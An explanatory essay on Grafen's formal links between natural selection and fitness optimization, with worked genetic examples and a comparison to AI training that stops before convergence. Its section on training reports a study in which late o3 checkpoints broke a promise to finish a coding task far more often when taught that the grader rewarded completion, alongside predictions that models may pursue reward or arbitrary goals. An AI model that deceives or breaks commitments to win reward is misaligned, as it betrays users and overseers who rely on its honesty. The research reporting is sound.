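# Maximization only at equilibrium: Grafen's links and AI training that stops before convergence

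## Background: selection, fitness and the training of models

Natural selection changes a population because some heritable variants leave more copies of themselves than others. Biologists often describe the resulting organisms as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring they leave. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar claim about trained models. Engineers repeatedly adjust a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward, and these writers expect the finished model to maximize reward. Both descriptions draw a conclusion about a product from the process that made it, which raises the question of when the process justifies the conclusion.

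The most explicit attempt to relate natural selection to optimal behaviour in organisms is the Formal Darwinism project of Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford. It consists of proofs, which he calls links, that connect changes in gene frequency with optimal behaviour by individuals. They establish full optimality only when selection has nothing left to act on, either among the variants present in a population or among those that might arise. Developers of AI models, by contrast, stop training before convergence, the point at which further training would change nothing.

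### Fitness

An organism's genotype is the set of genes it carries. Its phenotype is the body, physiology and behaviour that develop from those genes. Predators and mates respond to the phenotype, but parents pass on their genes. In the simplest model, set out in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008), genotype determines phenotype, and phenotype determines how many "successful gametes" an individual has, meaning eggs or sperm that end up in offspring alive at the next count. That number is the individual's fitness in this model, and for most purposes one can think of it as the number of successful offspring.

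Luck also affects how many offspring an animal has. Two birds with the same phenotype may fare differently because lightning kills one of them, so modellers usually work with the expected number of offspring, averaged over what might happen. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, call this absolute fitness and contrast it with relative fitness, which compares an individual's or a genotype's success with that of the rest of the population. The choice between them matters when good and bad years alternate, because offspring produced in a bad year, when the population is small, count for more. Grafen observed in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) that one offspring added to a population of ten is a tenth of the whole, whereas a thousand added to a million is a tenth of one per cent.

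An individual can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones. W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964 as the number of an individual's own offspring, minus those it owes to its particular neighbours, plus the effects of its own behaviour on the number of others' offspring, weighted by relatedness (one-half for a full sibling). Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, restate the rule that follows: selection favours a helpful act when the helper's loss is less than the recipient's gain multiplied by their relatedness, so it favours giving up one offspring if a full sibling gains more than two. This calculation requires that the contributions of different helpers add up. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, thinks this is unlikely to be exactly true in any real population, though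 it is approximately true when selection is weak in a particular sense.

### The maximizing-agent analogy and its critics

Davies, Krebs and West write in a leading textbook of behavioural ecology that "individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness." Ecologists typically apply this idea by listing the options open to an animal, asking which one a rational agent would pick if it wanted as many offspring as possible (or the highest inclusive fitness), and predicting that the animal will do that. Grafen named this the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy. It doesn't assume that the animal reasons, and it applies equally to plants.

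The analogy is attractive largely for practical reasons. Many genes may affect how a bird forages, and a field worker rarely knows which ones. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, point out that predictions from the analogy require only the effects of a behaviour on numbers of offspring and the relatedness of those involved. Researchers can often measure both. Levin and Grafen defend the analogy as an approximation, as do Wild and West.

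Most population geneticists, who study gene frequencies directly, doubt that theory supports even this much. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes one of them, A. W. F. Edwards, for whom "hill-climbing metaphors are too crude" to capture the effects of sexual inheritance. Offspring receive a reshuffled mixture of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped a parent may do harm in the new combination. The population's average fitness can therefore fall even when selection is the only force at work. In 1964, P. A. P. Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which average fitness falls in this way and the population settles far from any peak of average fitness.

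Selection can also fail to raise average fitness when an individual's success depends on what others do. Suppose that taller trees shade their neighbours and so produce more seed than shorter ones. Genes for height then spread, every tree spends more on its trunk, and the forest as a whole may produce less seed than before.

Grafen replies that the two camps have been arguing about different claims. Moran's result concerns the average fitness of a population as a function of its gene frequencies. Ecologists make a claim about an individual and the phenotypes open to it. In the forest example, each tree may well be growing to the best height available given the height of its neighbours. Grafen is right that a fall in average fitness does not refute the ecologists, but they still need an argument that leads from gene frequencies to the behaviour of individuals, and Birch doubts that theory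 alone can supply one. Grafen's attempt at such an argument joins two pieces of mathematics, one for each side of the dispute.

### The Price equation

The population geneticists' side comes from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Give each individual *i* a number *pᵢ*, the frequency of some gene within that individual, and a number *wᵢ*, its count of offspring. (In a sexual species *w* counts successful gametes, since each offspring has two parents.) If parents transmit the gene faithfully, its frequency in the next generation is the average of the parents' frequencies, with each parent counted once for every offspring:

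*p̄′* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Subtract the old average *p̄* from both sides, rearrange, and the change in gene frequency is

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average number of offspring, and the covariance, Cov(*w*, *p*), is the average of *w* × *p* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *p*. It is positive when carriers of the gene tend to have more offspring than non-carriers.

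Take four asexual individuals, the last two of which carry the gene.

| Individual | Offspring (*w*) | Gene (*p*) | *w* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The covariance is 1.25 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.25. Dividing by the average of 2 offspring gives a change of 0.125, so the gene's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Counting directly gives the same result, since five of the eight offspring have a parent with the gene, and 5/8 is 0.625.

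If individuals 1 and 4 carry the gene instead, and the offspring counts stay the same, the average of *w* × *p* drops to 1, the covariance is zero, and the frequency stays at 0.5. The individuals still differ in reproductive success, but carriers of the gene now have as many offspring on average as non-carriers. A particular gene's frequency can therefore stay constant in a population with such differences, while other genes spread. A different gene, carried only by individual 4, would still rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

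Price's full equation has a second term for any change in *p* between a parent and its gametes. Grafen removes it by assuming that there is no mutation and that each copy of a gene has a fair chance of entering a gamete, so that these changes average out to zero. The equation holds for any weighted sum of gene frequencies as well as for a single gene, and Grafen calls any such sum a p-score. For example, an animal's inherited tendency to grow tall, summed over a hundred genes of small effect, is a p-score, and the same formula gives its change.

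This generality comes with two limits. The equation covers only a single generation, because applying it again would require the full list of offspring genotypes, which it does not supply. It also takes the offspring counts as given, so it cannot be used to determine why individual 4 had three offspring or whether a different phenotype would have had four.

### Optimization programmes

Questions of that kind belong to the ecologists' side, and for them Grafen borrows a tool from economics, the optimization programme. It has two parts. The feasible set, written Φ, contains the phenotypes that count as available alternatives. The maximand, *f*, is a quantity that assigns a value to each of them. The programme is then the problem

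max *f*(φ), for φ in Φ

and a solution is any phenotype in the set that no other member beats.

A bird that can lay three, four or five eggs might raise an average of 2.1, 2.6 or 2.4 surviving young respectively. With surviving young as the maximand, the optimal clutch is four eggs. A bird able to carry twice as much food might do better with eight, but if no such bird is biologically possible, that phenotype is outside the feasible set and four is still optimal. If it were added to the set, four would no longer be optimal, even though the actual birds had not changed. A claim that an organism behaves optimally is therefore incomplete without both a maximand and a feasible set. The formalism accepts any set, as Birch notes, so biologists have to use their judgement to rule out fanciful alternatives.

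The programme contains no genes or generations. Writing it down doesn't commit anyone to the view that real birds solve it. Grafen counts this as one advantage, because one can first state the problem exactly and then ask under what conditions a population's members solve it.

### How developers train AI models

A language model such as the one behind a chatbot is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means changing the weights so that the model does better on a training objective. The objective may be a loss, which is a measure of error that training should lower, or a reward that training should raise.

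The usual method for lowering a loss is gradient descent. A computer calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For example, with one weight *x* and the loss (*x* − 3)², the slope at *x* = 0 is −6. Starting there with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and reaches about 2.68 after ten steps. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the best value, 3, so the weight keeps getting closer but never reaches it. Real networks have far less regular losses, and each step uses only a small sample of the data, which makes the path noisy.

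Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so even the best possible model would have a loss above zero. A pretrained model can continue documents of all kinds, and much of its later behaviour draws on what it learned during pretraining.

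Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model now acts, by writing an answer or a computer program, and an automated grader scores the result. The score is the reward. The model's policy is its rule for choosing actions: given the situation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action, which for a language model normally means each possible next token. In the basic form of the method, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later rewards discounted:

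*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*rₜ₊₁* + γ²*rₜ₊₂* + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an attempt. Without discounting, every token in the attempt has the same return, so a pointless step in a successful program gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Actions that the model never tries get no credit, however much reward they would have earned.

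Researchers disagree about what sort of model this produces. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list three predictions from the literature: that powerful models will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will instead build up a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, and that a model may end up with almost any long-term goal. A model of each kind could score very well in training, so the score alone is not enough to tell which prediction is right. Mallen and Shlegeris also doubt that training will make models' behaviour fully optimal.

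Some direct evidence now exists on the first prediction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They used synthetic documents to teach one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and to teach the other the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time under the first belief and 9 per cent under the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

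The result shows that a model can come to aim at reward, and that in this run the tendency grew with training, but not that the late version came close to the highest reward it could have earned. A model may aim at reward and pursue it badly, or collect nearly all the reward on offer through habits that involve no idea of reward. The biologists' "as if" concerns only what an organism does, compared with what else it could have done. Its nearest counterpart for a trained model is a claim about the model's behaviour and score, not its motives.

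## What Grafen's links prove

Each of Grafen's links is an "if … then" statement connecting a fact about optimal behaviour to a fact about gene frequencies. Grafen proved four of them in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002). In 2008 he proved the two central ones again in a much simpler setting, which is the easier place to start.

A further model has to connect the Price equation with an optimization programme. In the simple version, individual *i* has a phenotype φᵢ, which alone determines its number of successful gametes, *wᵢ* = ω(φᵢ). The maximand is the same function, *f* = ω. Grafen makes no assumption about how genes produce phenotypes, so the results hold for traits that depend on one gene or on hundreds, whether or not those genes interact.

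### Scope for selection

A population has scope for selection if the average of some possible p-score would change between this generation and the next. It has no scope for selection if

Δ*p̄* = 0 for every possible p-score *p*

The word "possible" matters here because Grafen's *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (2006) allows "hypothetical p-scores" as well as p-scores built from actual genes. A hypothetical p-score assigns a number to each individual, whether or not any genes in the population correspond to those numbers.

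There is no scope for selection exactly when all individuals have the same number of offspring. If their offspring counts *w* differ at all, *w* itself can serve as the p-score. The covariance of *w* with itself is its variance, which is positive, so the average of this p-score rises and there is scope for selection. If the counts are all equal, the covariance of *w* with any p-score is zero.

A narrower definition would consider only genes that the population contains. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, compared the two definitions, which can give different answers. Suppose that genes A and B each help their carrier only when the other is absent. In a population of four, the individual with neither gene has 1 offspring, the one with only A has 3, the one with only B has 3, and the one with both has 1. Carriers of A average two offspring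 and so do non-carriers, and the same is true of B. Neither gene changes in frequency, so on the narrower definition there is no scope for selection. On Grafen's definition there is, because a gene carried by just the two individuals with 3 offspring would rise in frequency from 0.5 to 0.75.

In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) interpret the wide definition biologically as meaning that, given the offspring counts, gene frequencies would change if the right genetic variation were present. They grant that this definition may still look like "a rather devious way of forging a link" between selection and optimality. They don't think either definition is the correct one, and prefer to ask what follows from each.

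### Potential for selection

Scope for selection depends only on the individuals alive now. Potential for selection also depends on the feasible set Φ, and exists if some phenotype in Φ would have spread had it been present.

To test for it, Grafen imagines replacing one individual's phenotype with an alternative, α. He gives that individual a p-score of 1 and everyone else a p-score of 0, and asks whether the average p-score rises. Suppose that all *n* individuals had the same number of offspring before the replacement, and let δ = ω(α) − ω(φᵢ) be the difference it makes to individual *i*. Then

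Cov(*w*, *p*) = δ × (*n* − 1)/*n*²

This is positive exactly when δ is positive. In a population with no scope for selection, the absence of potential for selection therefore means that

ω(α) ≤ ω(φᵢ) for every individual *i* and every α in Φ

For example, if four individuals would have two offspring each and one is given a phenotype that yields three instead, δ is 1 and the covariance is 3/16. Dividing by the new average of 2.25 offspring gives a change of 1/12, so that individual's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3. This matches a direct count, since it produced three of the nine offspring.

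### The four links

Write *f*\* for the highest value of the maximand that any phenotype in Φ attains. In plain words and symbols, the links that Grafen proved are these:

| Link | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every individual is optimal: *f*(φᵢ) = *f*\* for all *i* | there is no scope and no potential for selection |
| 2 | all individuals are suboptimal, but equally so: *f*(φᵢ) = *c* < *f*\* for all *i* | there is no scope for selection, but there is potential |
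| 3 | individuals attain different values of *f* | there is scope for selection, and each p-score changes by its covariance with the attained values |
| 4 | there is no scope and no potential for selection | every individual is optimal |

In the 2002 version, the maximand is an individual's number of successful gametes relative to the population average, *w*/*w̄*, averaged over chance events. The covariance in Link 3 therefore doesn't need to be divided by *w̄* again.

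Four individuals are enough to illustrate all four links. Let the best phenotype in the feasible set yield three offspring.

| Offspring counts | Scope for selection | Potential for selection | Links whose "if" part is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | No | No | 1 and 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | No | Yes | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 |

With offspring counts of 3, 3, 3, 3, no gene can become more common, because carriers and non-carriers have the same number of offspring however the gene is distributed. If one of the four were a newcomer with a worse phenotype and had two offspring instead of three, its share would fall from 1/4 to 2/11.

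With offspring counts of 2, 2, 2, 2, gene frequencies also stay constant, this time because all individuals fall equally short of what they could achieve, which leaves selection no differences to act on. A phenotype that produced three offspring would spread if it appeared.

Selection is in progress when the counts are 1, 2, 2, 3, as in the earlier example of the Price equation. A gene carried only by the fourth individual spreads, and so far only that individual behaves optimally.

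The links are conditionals, so they hold in every population that meets their assumptions, not only at equilibrium, and Link 3 is explicitly about change. Grafen stresses this as a difference from earlier attempts to connect population genetics with optimal phenotypes, which dealt only with the final outcome of evolution. Only Links 1 and 4 connect the state of a population with everyone in it being optimal.

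As Birch notes, Links 1, 2 and 3 together imply Link 4. Suppose that a population has neither scope nor potential for selection. Its members cannot differ in the value they attain, because by Link 3 there would then be scope for selection. They cannot be equally suboptimal, because by Link 2 there would then be potential for selection. So they must all be optimal. Link 4 is still worth stating because it alone starts from the mechanics of inheritance and ends with a conclusion about behaviour.

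Okasha and Paternotte point out that in any population, all members are optimal, all are equally suboptimal, or they differ, so exactly one of the "if" parts of Links 1 to 3 is true. The other two links hold only trivially because their "if" parts are false, just as "if it rains, the match is off" holds on a dry day. Grafen suggested in 2014 that ecologists could get what they need if the links hold in a significant way and not just trivially. Okasha and Paternotte answer that this cannot separate the ordinary cases, where selection leads to optimal phenotypes, from exceptional ones, because two of the three links hold trivially in every case.

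### The two proofs

The 2008 proofs are short. The first starts from optimality and derives the absence of selection (Link 1):

1. Suppose that every individual's phenotype solves the optimization programme with feasible set Φ.
2. All individuals then attain the same value of *f*, because anyone with a lower value than another would not have solved the programme.
3. Since *f* = ω, all the offspring counts *wᵢ* are equal.
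4. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so Cov(*w*, *p*) = 0 for every possible p-score.
5. If meiosis is fair, the covariance is the only source of change in the Price equation. No p-score changes, so there is no scope for selection.
6. Because every φᵢ is a solution, ω(α) ≤ ω(φᵢ) for every α in Φ. This is the condition for no potential for selection.

The second runs in the opposite direction (Link 4):

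1. Suppose that no possible p-score changes and that no phenotype in Φ would spread.
2. If meiosis is fair, Cov(*w*, *p*) must be zero for every possible p-score.
3. This can happen only if all the *wᵢ* are equal. Otherwise the counts themselves would be a p-score with positive covariance.
4. The absence of potential for selection then gives ω(α) ≤ ω(φᵢ) for every individual and every α in Φ.
5. Since *f* = ω, no phenotype in the set beats the one that any individual has. Every individual solves the programme.

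Step 3 of the second proof depends on the wide definition of a p-score. If only the genes A and B are considered, counts of 1, 3, 3, 1 give zero for every covariance even though they differ. Otherwise the proofs contain few surprises, and Grafen agrees that they "mainly just track notation". They are useful because they show which step needs each assumption.

### Where fair meiosis comes in

Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Both proofs need it to be fair to every copy of a gene, because this removes the second term of the full Price equation:

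*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E[*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*]

Here E is the average over individuals, and Δ*pᵢ* is the difference between a gene's frequency in individual *i* and its frequency in that individual's successful gametes. Without fairness, Link 1 can fail. Suppose everyone has one copy of a gene and one of a rival version, and everyone has three successful gametes, which is the maximum. If the gene gets into two of every three, its frequency rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though every individual is optimal.

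Fairness alone does not quite make the second term zero in the simple model. An animal with one copy of the gene and three successful gametes cannot pass the gene on in exactly half of them. Grafen ignores this in the first version of the proofs and admits to "minor sweeping under the carpet".

He then repairs the gap by bringing chance into the model. A state of nature is a full specification of everything that chance decides, from the weather to which copy of each gene enters each gamete. Each state has a probability. Fair transmission now means that an individual's Δ*pᵢ* averages zero over the states in which it has any given number of successful gametes. The second term then vanishes exactly from the expected change, leaving

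E[Δ*p̄*] = Cov(*pᵢ*, E[*wᵢ*/*w̄*])

where E is now the average over states of nature. "No scope for selection" means that the expected change in every possible p-score is zero, and the two proofs go through with the same steps.

This version also shows that an optimal individual maximizes its expected relative number of offspring, meaning its offspring divided by the population average for the same year. Simply putting expected offspring into the original proof would have missed this. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that the average individual has four offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. A rare phenotype that always has two offspring has fewer on average, 2 against 2.5. But relative to the population, it scores 0.5 in a good year and 2 in a bad one, an average of 1.25, while the ordinary phenotype scores 1 in both, so the rare phenotype's expected frequency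 rises.

The optimal behaviour can be quite sophisticated. In an example from Grafen's 2006 paper, an animal chooses between eating, with a payoff of 1.05 if a predator is far away and 0.84 if it is near, and hiding, with a payoff of 0.9. Suppose the predator is near half the time. An animal that cannot hear should always eat, for an average of 0.945. Suppose also that the reeds rustle loudly half the time, and that the predator is near 80 per cent of the time when they do and 20 per cent of the time when they don't. Eating after a loud rustle averages only 0.882, so an animal that can hear should hide then and eat otherwise, for an overall average of 0.954. Link 4 requires the animal to act as if it knew these probabilities and updated them correctly, provided the feasible set includes responses to sound. If the set contains only deaf animals, always eating is optimal.

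### What the proofs assume

The links hold for any number of genes, with any pattern of interaction or physical linkage. But they depend on other assumptions, several of which are severely restrictive.

Grafen's assumptions about inheritance are that transmission is fair, there is no mutation, and generations do not overlap. He expects a realistically low mutation rate to disturb the results little. Birch is less comfortable leaving mutation out, because the long-run outcome of evolution depends on whether mutation can change how genes produce traits. The definition of potential for selection refers to hypothetical new phenotypes, but nothing in the model produces them.

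All the genes in a p-score must also follow the same pattern of inheritance. A man with one son and one daughter has two successful gametes for his ordinary chromosomes, one for his X chromosome (through the daughter), one for his Y chromosome (through the son), and none for his mitochondria, which children inherit from their mothers. Different parts of the genome therefore have different maximands. Grafen expects the ordinary chromosomes to prevail when these conflict, because they carry so many more genes, but that argument is separate from the links.

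A second requirement is that all individuals face the same problem. Lightning may kill one bird and spare another, as long as both ran the same risk beforehand. Grafen needs this requirement to replace a whole population with the single decision-maker of an optimization programme. It excludes cases where some individuals start life with better care than others, or where parents pass on advantages through culture. Differences of sex or size cause similar difficulties.

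The 2002 links also exclude social behaviour and frequency dependence, in which the success of a phenotype depends on how common it is. For example, they don't cover a tree in a crowded forest, because its seed production depends on the height of its neighbours. Birch reports that Gardner and Welch propose treating the phenotypes of others as part of the environment that everyone shares. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* favours a related approach, which compares a rare mutant with the phenotype already established. Under both approaches, a phenotype is optimal only given what the rest of the population is doing, and it may no longer be optimal if the others change.

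### The extension to relatives

Grafen extended the links to social behaviour in 2006. Suppose that *bᵢⱼ* is the number of offspring that individual *i*'s actions add to, or subtract from, the total of individual *j*. If these effects add up, then leaving aside differences in the number of gene copies that individuals carry, *j*'s success is

*wⱼ* = 1 + Σᵢ *bᵢⱼ*

The Price equation groups these effects by the individual who receives them. Grafen regroups them by the individual who causes them, weighting each effect on another by relatedness, *r*. The quantity that emerges for individual *i* is

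*bᵢᵢ* + Σ *r bᵢⱼ*, summed over all others *j*

This is Hamilton's inclusive fitness, apart from the basic unit of reproduction that everyone has. The regrouping leaves a remainder, which suitable values of *r* make negligible. Given these values, Grafen proved four propositions that match the earlier links, with inclusive fitness as the quantity being maximized.

This result also assumes that effects on offspring numbers add up and depend only on the phenotype of the individual who acts. It still excludes frequency dependence. Lehmann and Rousset object that requiring phenotypes to have additive effects is stronger than requiring genes to have them, which is all that Hamilton's 1964 model needed. The stronger requirement rules out cases in which the result of one animal's behaviour depends on another's behaviour.

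Grafen himself describes how easily a social case can fall outside the 2006 model. In some bees and wasps, sisters build a nest together. Suppose that a female can give up two daughters of her own so that her sister has four instead of two, and that she weights the extra daughters by 0.75. She gives up 2 offspring and gains the equivalent of 1.5, so by this count she should not help. But if two daughters together have a 10 per cent chance of founding a nest and four have a 60 per cent chance, she gives up 0.1 expected nests and gains 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, so she should help. The third and fourth daughters add more to the chance of a nest than the first two, and the model cannot represent this difference.

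### One generation at a time

Even where every assumption holds, the links do not provide a forecast, because the Price equation covers only one generation. In the example of the harmful pair of genes, everyone has three offspring if half the population carries only A and the other half only B, but everyone has one if half carries both genes and half carries neither. The gene frequencies are 0.5 in both populations, so knowing them is not enough to predict which of the two a generation will resemble. Population geneticists call a model like this dynamically insufficient, because it lacks the information needed to apply it again to the next generation.

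Grafen defends the choice with two good reasons to accept the limitation, though they do not remove it. The links are exact for the single generation they cover, and a model with less genetic detail can include more of what ecologists study, such as uncertainty and the use of information.

Grafen wrote in 2008 that the links do not directly show when one can expect every individual in a population to be optimal, "nor even whether that is to be expected", and that such conclusions would need further assumptions about how gene frequencies change. He did think the links suggest that a population at equilibrium will often be at or near optimality. He also summarized the results about selection in progress as "gene frequencies change so as to move towards optimality", which is a stronger claim than Link 3 supports. With counts of 1, 3, 3, 1, half the individuals are suboptimal and Link 3 applies,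 but neither gene's frequency changes.

Okasha and Paternotte argue that the links do not achieve the project's larger aim of justifying behavioural ecologists' working assumption that animals are well designed. That assumption requires that the phenotypes available to selection are varied enough to include good designs, and that the genetic system does not stop the best one from taking over. The links establish neither condition, since they would still hold if genetic obstacles to optimality were everywhere. This objection seems right, and Grafen concedes most of it. The links remain true, but justifying the assumption requires evidence about real populations.

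### The links as axioms for fitness

The links have another use that does not depend on organisms being optimal. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how to define fitness. Okasha and Paternotte propose treating the links as axioms that a quantity must satisfy to count as fitness. The links' weakness is then an advantage, because axioms are more informative the less they assume.

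Link 3 alone determines the measure up to an added constant. Suppose that *F* and *G* both satisfy it. Every possible p-score then has the same covariance with *F* as with *G*, and so zero covariance with *F* − *G*. But *F* − *G* is itself a possible p-score, so its covariance with itself, which is its variance, must be zero. The difference is therefore the same for everyone. In the population with 1, 2, 2 and 3 offspring, the relative counts are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. Link 3 would still hold if ten were added to each of these values, but it would fail if they were doubled, because the predicted change in gene frequency would be twice the actual change.

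Grafen welcomed readings of his project as "axiomatizing fitness" in his 2014 reply to commentators, *The formal darwinism project in outline*. A later paper in the project, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, similarly says that one main purpose of the explicit results on maximization was to establish that the measure of fitness deserved its name. It derives a Price equation for populations with fluctuating numbers and different classes of individual, but does not link it to an optimization programme.

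## Equilibrium, absence of selectable variation and maximum are three different things

Grafen's links concern one generation at a time, but biologists who say that selection maximizes fitness usually mean over a longer period. They mean either that evolution comes to rest at a maximum (an endpoint claim) or that it moves towards one (a direction claim). A few simple genetic examples show that these claims differ from each other and from what Grafen proved.

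### Four claims about maximization

Birch divides the claims again by whether they concern the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual compared with what it could have achieved by acting differently. This gives four claims, which he labels MAX-A to MAX-D.

| | Endpoint claim | Direction claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum (MAX-A) | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises average fitness (MAX-B) |
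| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the best phenotype in the feasible set (MAX-C) | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards a state where every individual has the best phenotype (MAX-D) |

"Equilibrium" here means population-genetic equilibrium, in which the frequencies of the genes present in the population no longer change. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

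Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of the four claims implies any other. For instance, selection might increase fitness whenever it changes a population, yet still leave the population short of a maximum. Or every maximum might be an equilibrium that selection rarely reaches.

The two claims about average fitness hold in the simplest textbook models, which have a single gene with constant effects, random mating, and differences only in survival. Outside those models they often fail. Moran's model of two interacting genes is a counterexample to both. When an individual's success depends on what others do, a population can settle at a minimum of average fitness.

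The links concern individuals, so they could support only the bottom row of the table. In 2006 Grafen offered a "broad interpretation" of them that covers both columns. On this reading, selection always changes gene frequencies "in the direction of increasing inclusive fitness", and individuals maximize their inclusive fitness at any equilibrium where no feasible mutation can spread. Birch credits Grafen with admitting that this interpretation needs qualifications, which turn out to be large.

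### An equilibrium where most individuals are not optimal

The standard hard case is sickle-cell anaemia. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene (call it B) and one copy of the ordinary version (A) resist the disease. People with two copies of B have severe anaemia. Geneticists call this heterozygote advantage, because the individual with two different versions, the heterozygote, does best. Suppose that the fitnesses are these:

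| Genotype | AA | AB | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |

While B is rare, almost every copy of it is in an AB individual, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more of its copies end up in BB individuals, and its advantage shrinks. Write *p* for the frequency of A. Under random mating, a copy of A has another A as its partner with probability *p* and a B otherwise, and the same is true of a copy of B. The two genes do equally well when

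0.9*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.889. Selection returns the population to this point from either side. At birth, about 79 per cent of individuals are then AA, 20 per cent are AB and 1 per cent are BB, and the average fitness is 0.911.

The endpoint claim about average fitness is true here, since no other gene frequency gives a higher average under random mating. The endpoint claim about individuals is false, since four-fifths of the population have a phenotype worse than the best one available. Birch notes that the two claims contradict each other in this case, unless they refer to different timescales.

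Grafen's condition does not hold at this equilibrium either. The frequencies of A and B do not change, but a hypothetical gene carried only by the AB individuals would rise from 19.8 to 21.7 per cent in one generation, so there is scope for selection under Grafen's wide definition. There is also potential for selection, because resistance to malaria is in the feasible set and goes with higher fitness.

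The direction claims come apart as well. If the population starts with A and B equally common and mates at random, it develops as follows:

| | Frequency of A | Share with the best phenotype (AB) | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 50% | 0.775 |
| After one generation | 0.613 | 47% | 0.843 |
| Equilibrium | 0.889 | 20% | 0.911 |

Selection raises average fitness by removing copies of B, especially those in BB individuals, which have very low fitness. But this leaves fewer copies of B to form AB individuals, so the best phenotype becomes less common.

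### A population of optimal individuals that changes at once

Now suppose every individual in the population is AB. All have the best phenotype and the same fitness. No possible p-score covaries with fitness, so there is no scope for selection, and no phenotype in the feasible set would do better, so there is no potential for selection. The conditions of Links 1 and 4 both hold.

This lasts for one generation. Each parent passes on A or B with equal probability, so the offspring are 25 per cent AA, 50 per cent AB and 25 per cent BB. Average fitness drops from 1 to 0.775 without any selection. The gene frequencies are still one-half each, as the links require, but the individuals now differ in fitness, so selection begins. The population goes through the stages in the table above and ends with a fifth of its members optimal. Grafen discussed examples like this one, and wrote in 2014 that a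 population of optimal phenotypes can "move far away from that state".

The same case shows the limits of an older result that biologists often cite for the direction claim about average fitness, R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930). Fisher assigned each gene an average effect on fitness, chosen so that adding up the effects of an individual's genes predicts its fitness as closely as possible. His theorem concerns the change in average fitness that would occur if gene frequencies changed while these average effects stayed fixed. In a version for separate generations,

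partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance / average fitness

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects account for. The partial change is this variance divided by average fitness, so it cannot be negative, although the total change can be. When the all-AB population reproduces, its gene frequencies stay the same and the partial change is zero, but average fitness falls by 0.225 to 0.775. In the next generation the additive variance is 0.061, which gives a partial change of 0.079. Average fitness actually rises by 0.068, because the average effects shift as B becomes rarer.

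Biologists disagree about whether the partial change is the part due to selection. Grafen has treated it that way, but Birch sides with those who reject this view. He argues that selection alters the average effects by altering gene frequencies, so the theorem leaves out part of what selection does. The numbers above support Birch, since only selection changed the gene frequencies in that generation.

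### Selection that never arrives

In both sickle-cell examples the population at least settles eventually. Birch's other hard case is a population that plays rock-paper-scissors. Suppose there are three asexual types, and a type's average number of offspring is 1, plus the share of the population it beats, minus the share that beats it. If the population starts with 60 per cent Rock, 20 per cent Paper and 20 per cent Scissors, Paper averages 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 offspring, Rock 1 and Scissors 0.6.

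| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| 8 | 1% | 32% | 67% |

Paper spreads and Rock declines. Once Paper is common, Scissors has the most offspring, and after that Rock recovers. Grafen's 2002 proofs exclude frequency dependence. But if we treat the current mix of types as part of the environment, as Gardner and Welch propose, Link 3 is true in every generation. In the first generation, for example, the covariance between carrying a gene for Paper and number of offspring is 0.08, so Paper rises from 20 to 28 per cent.

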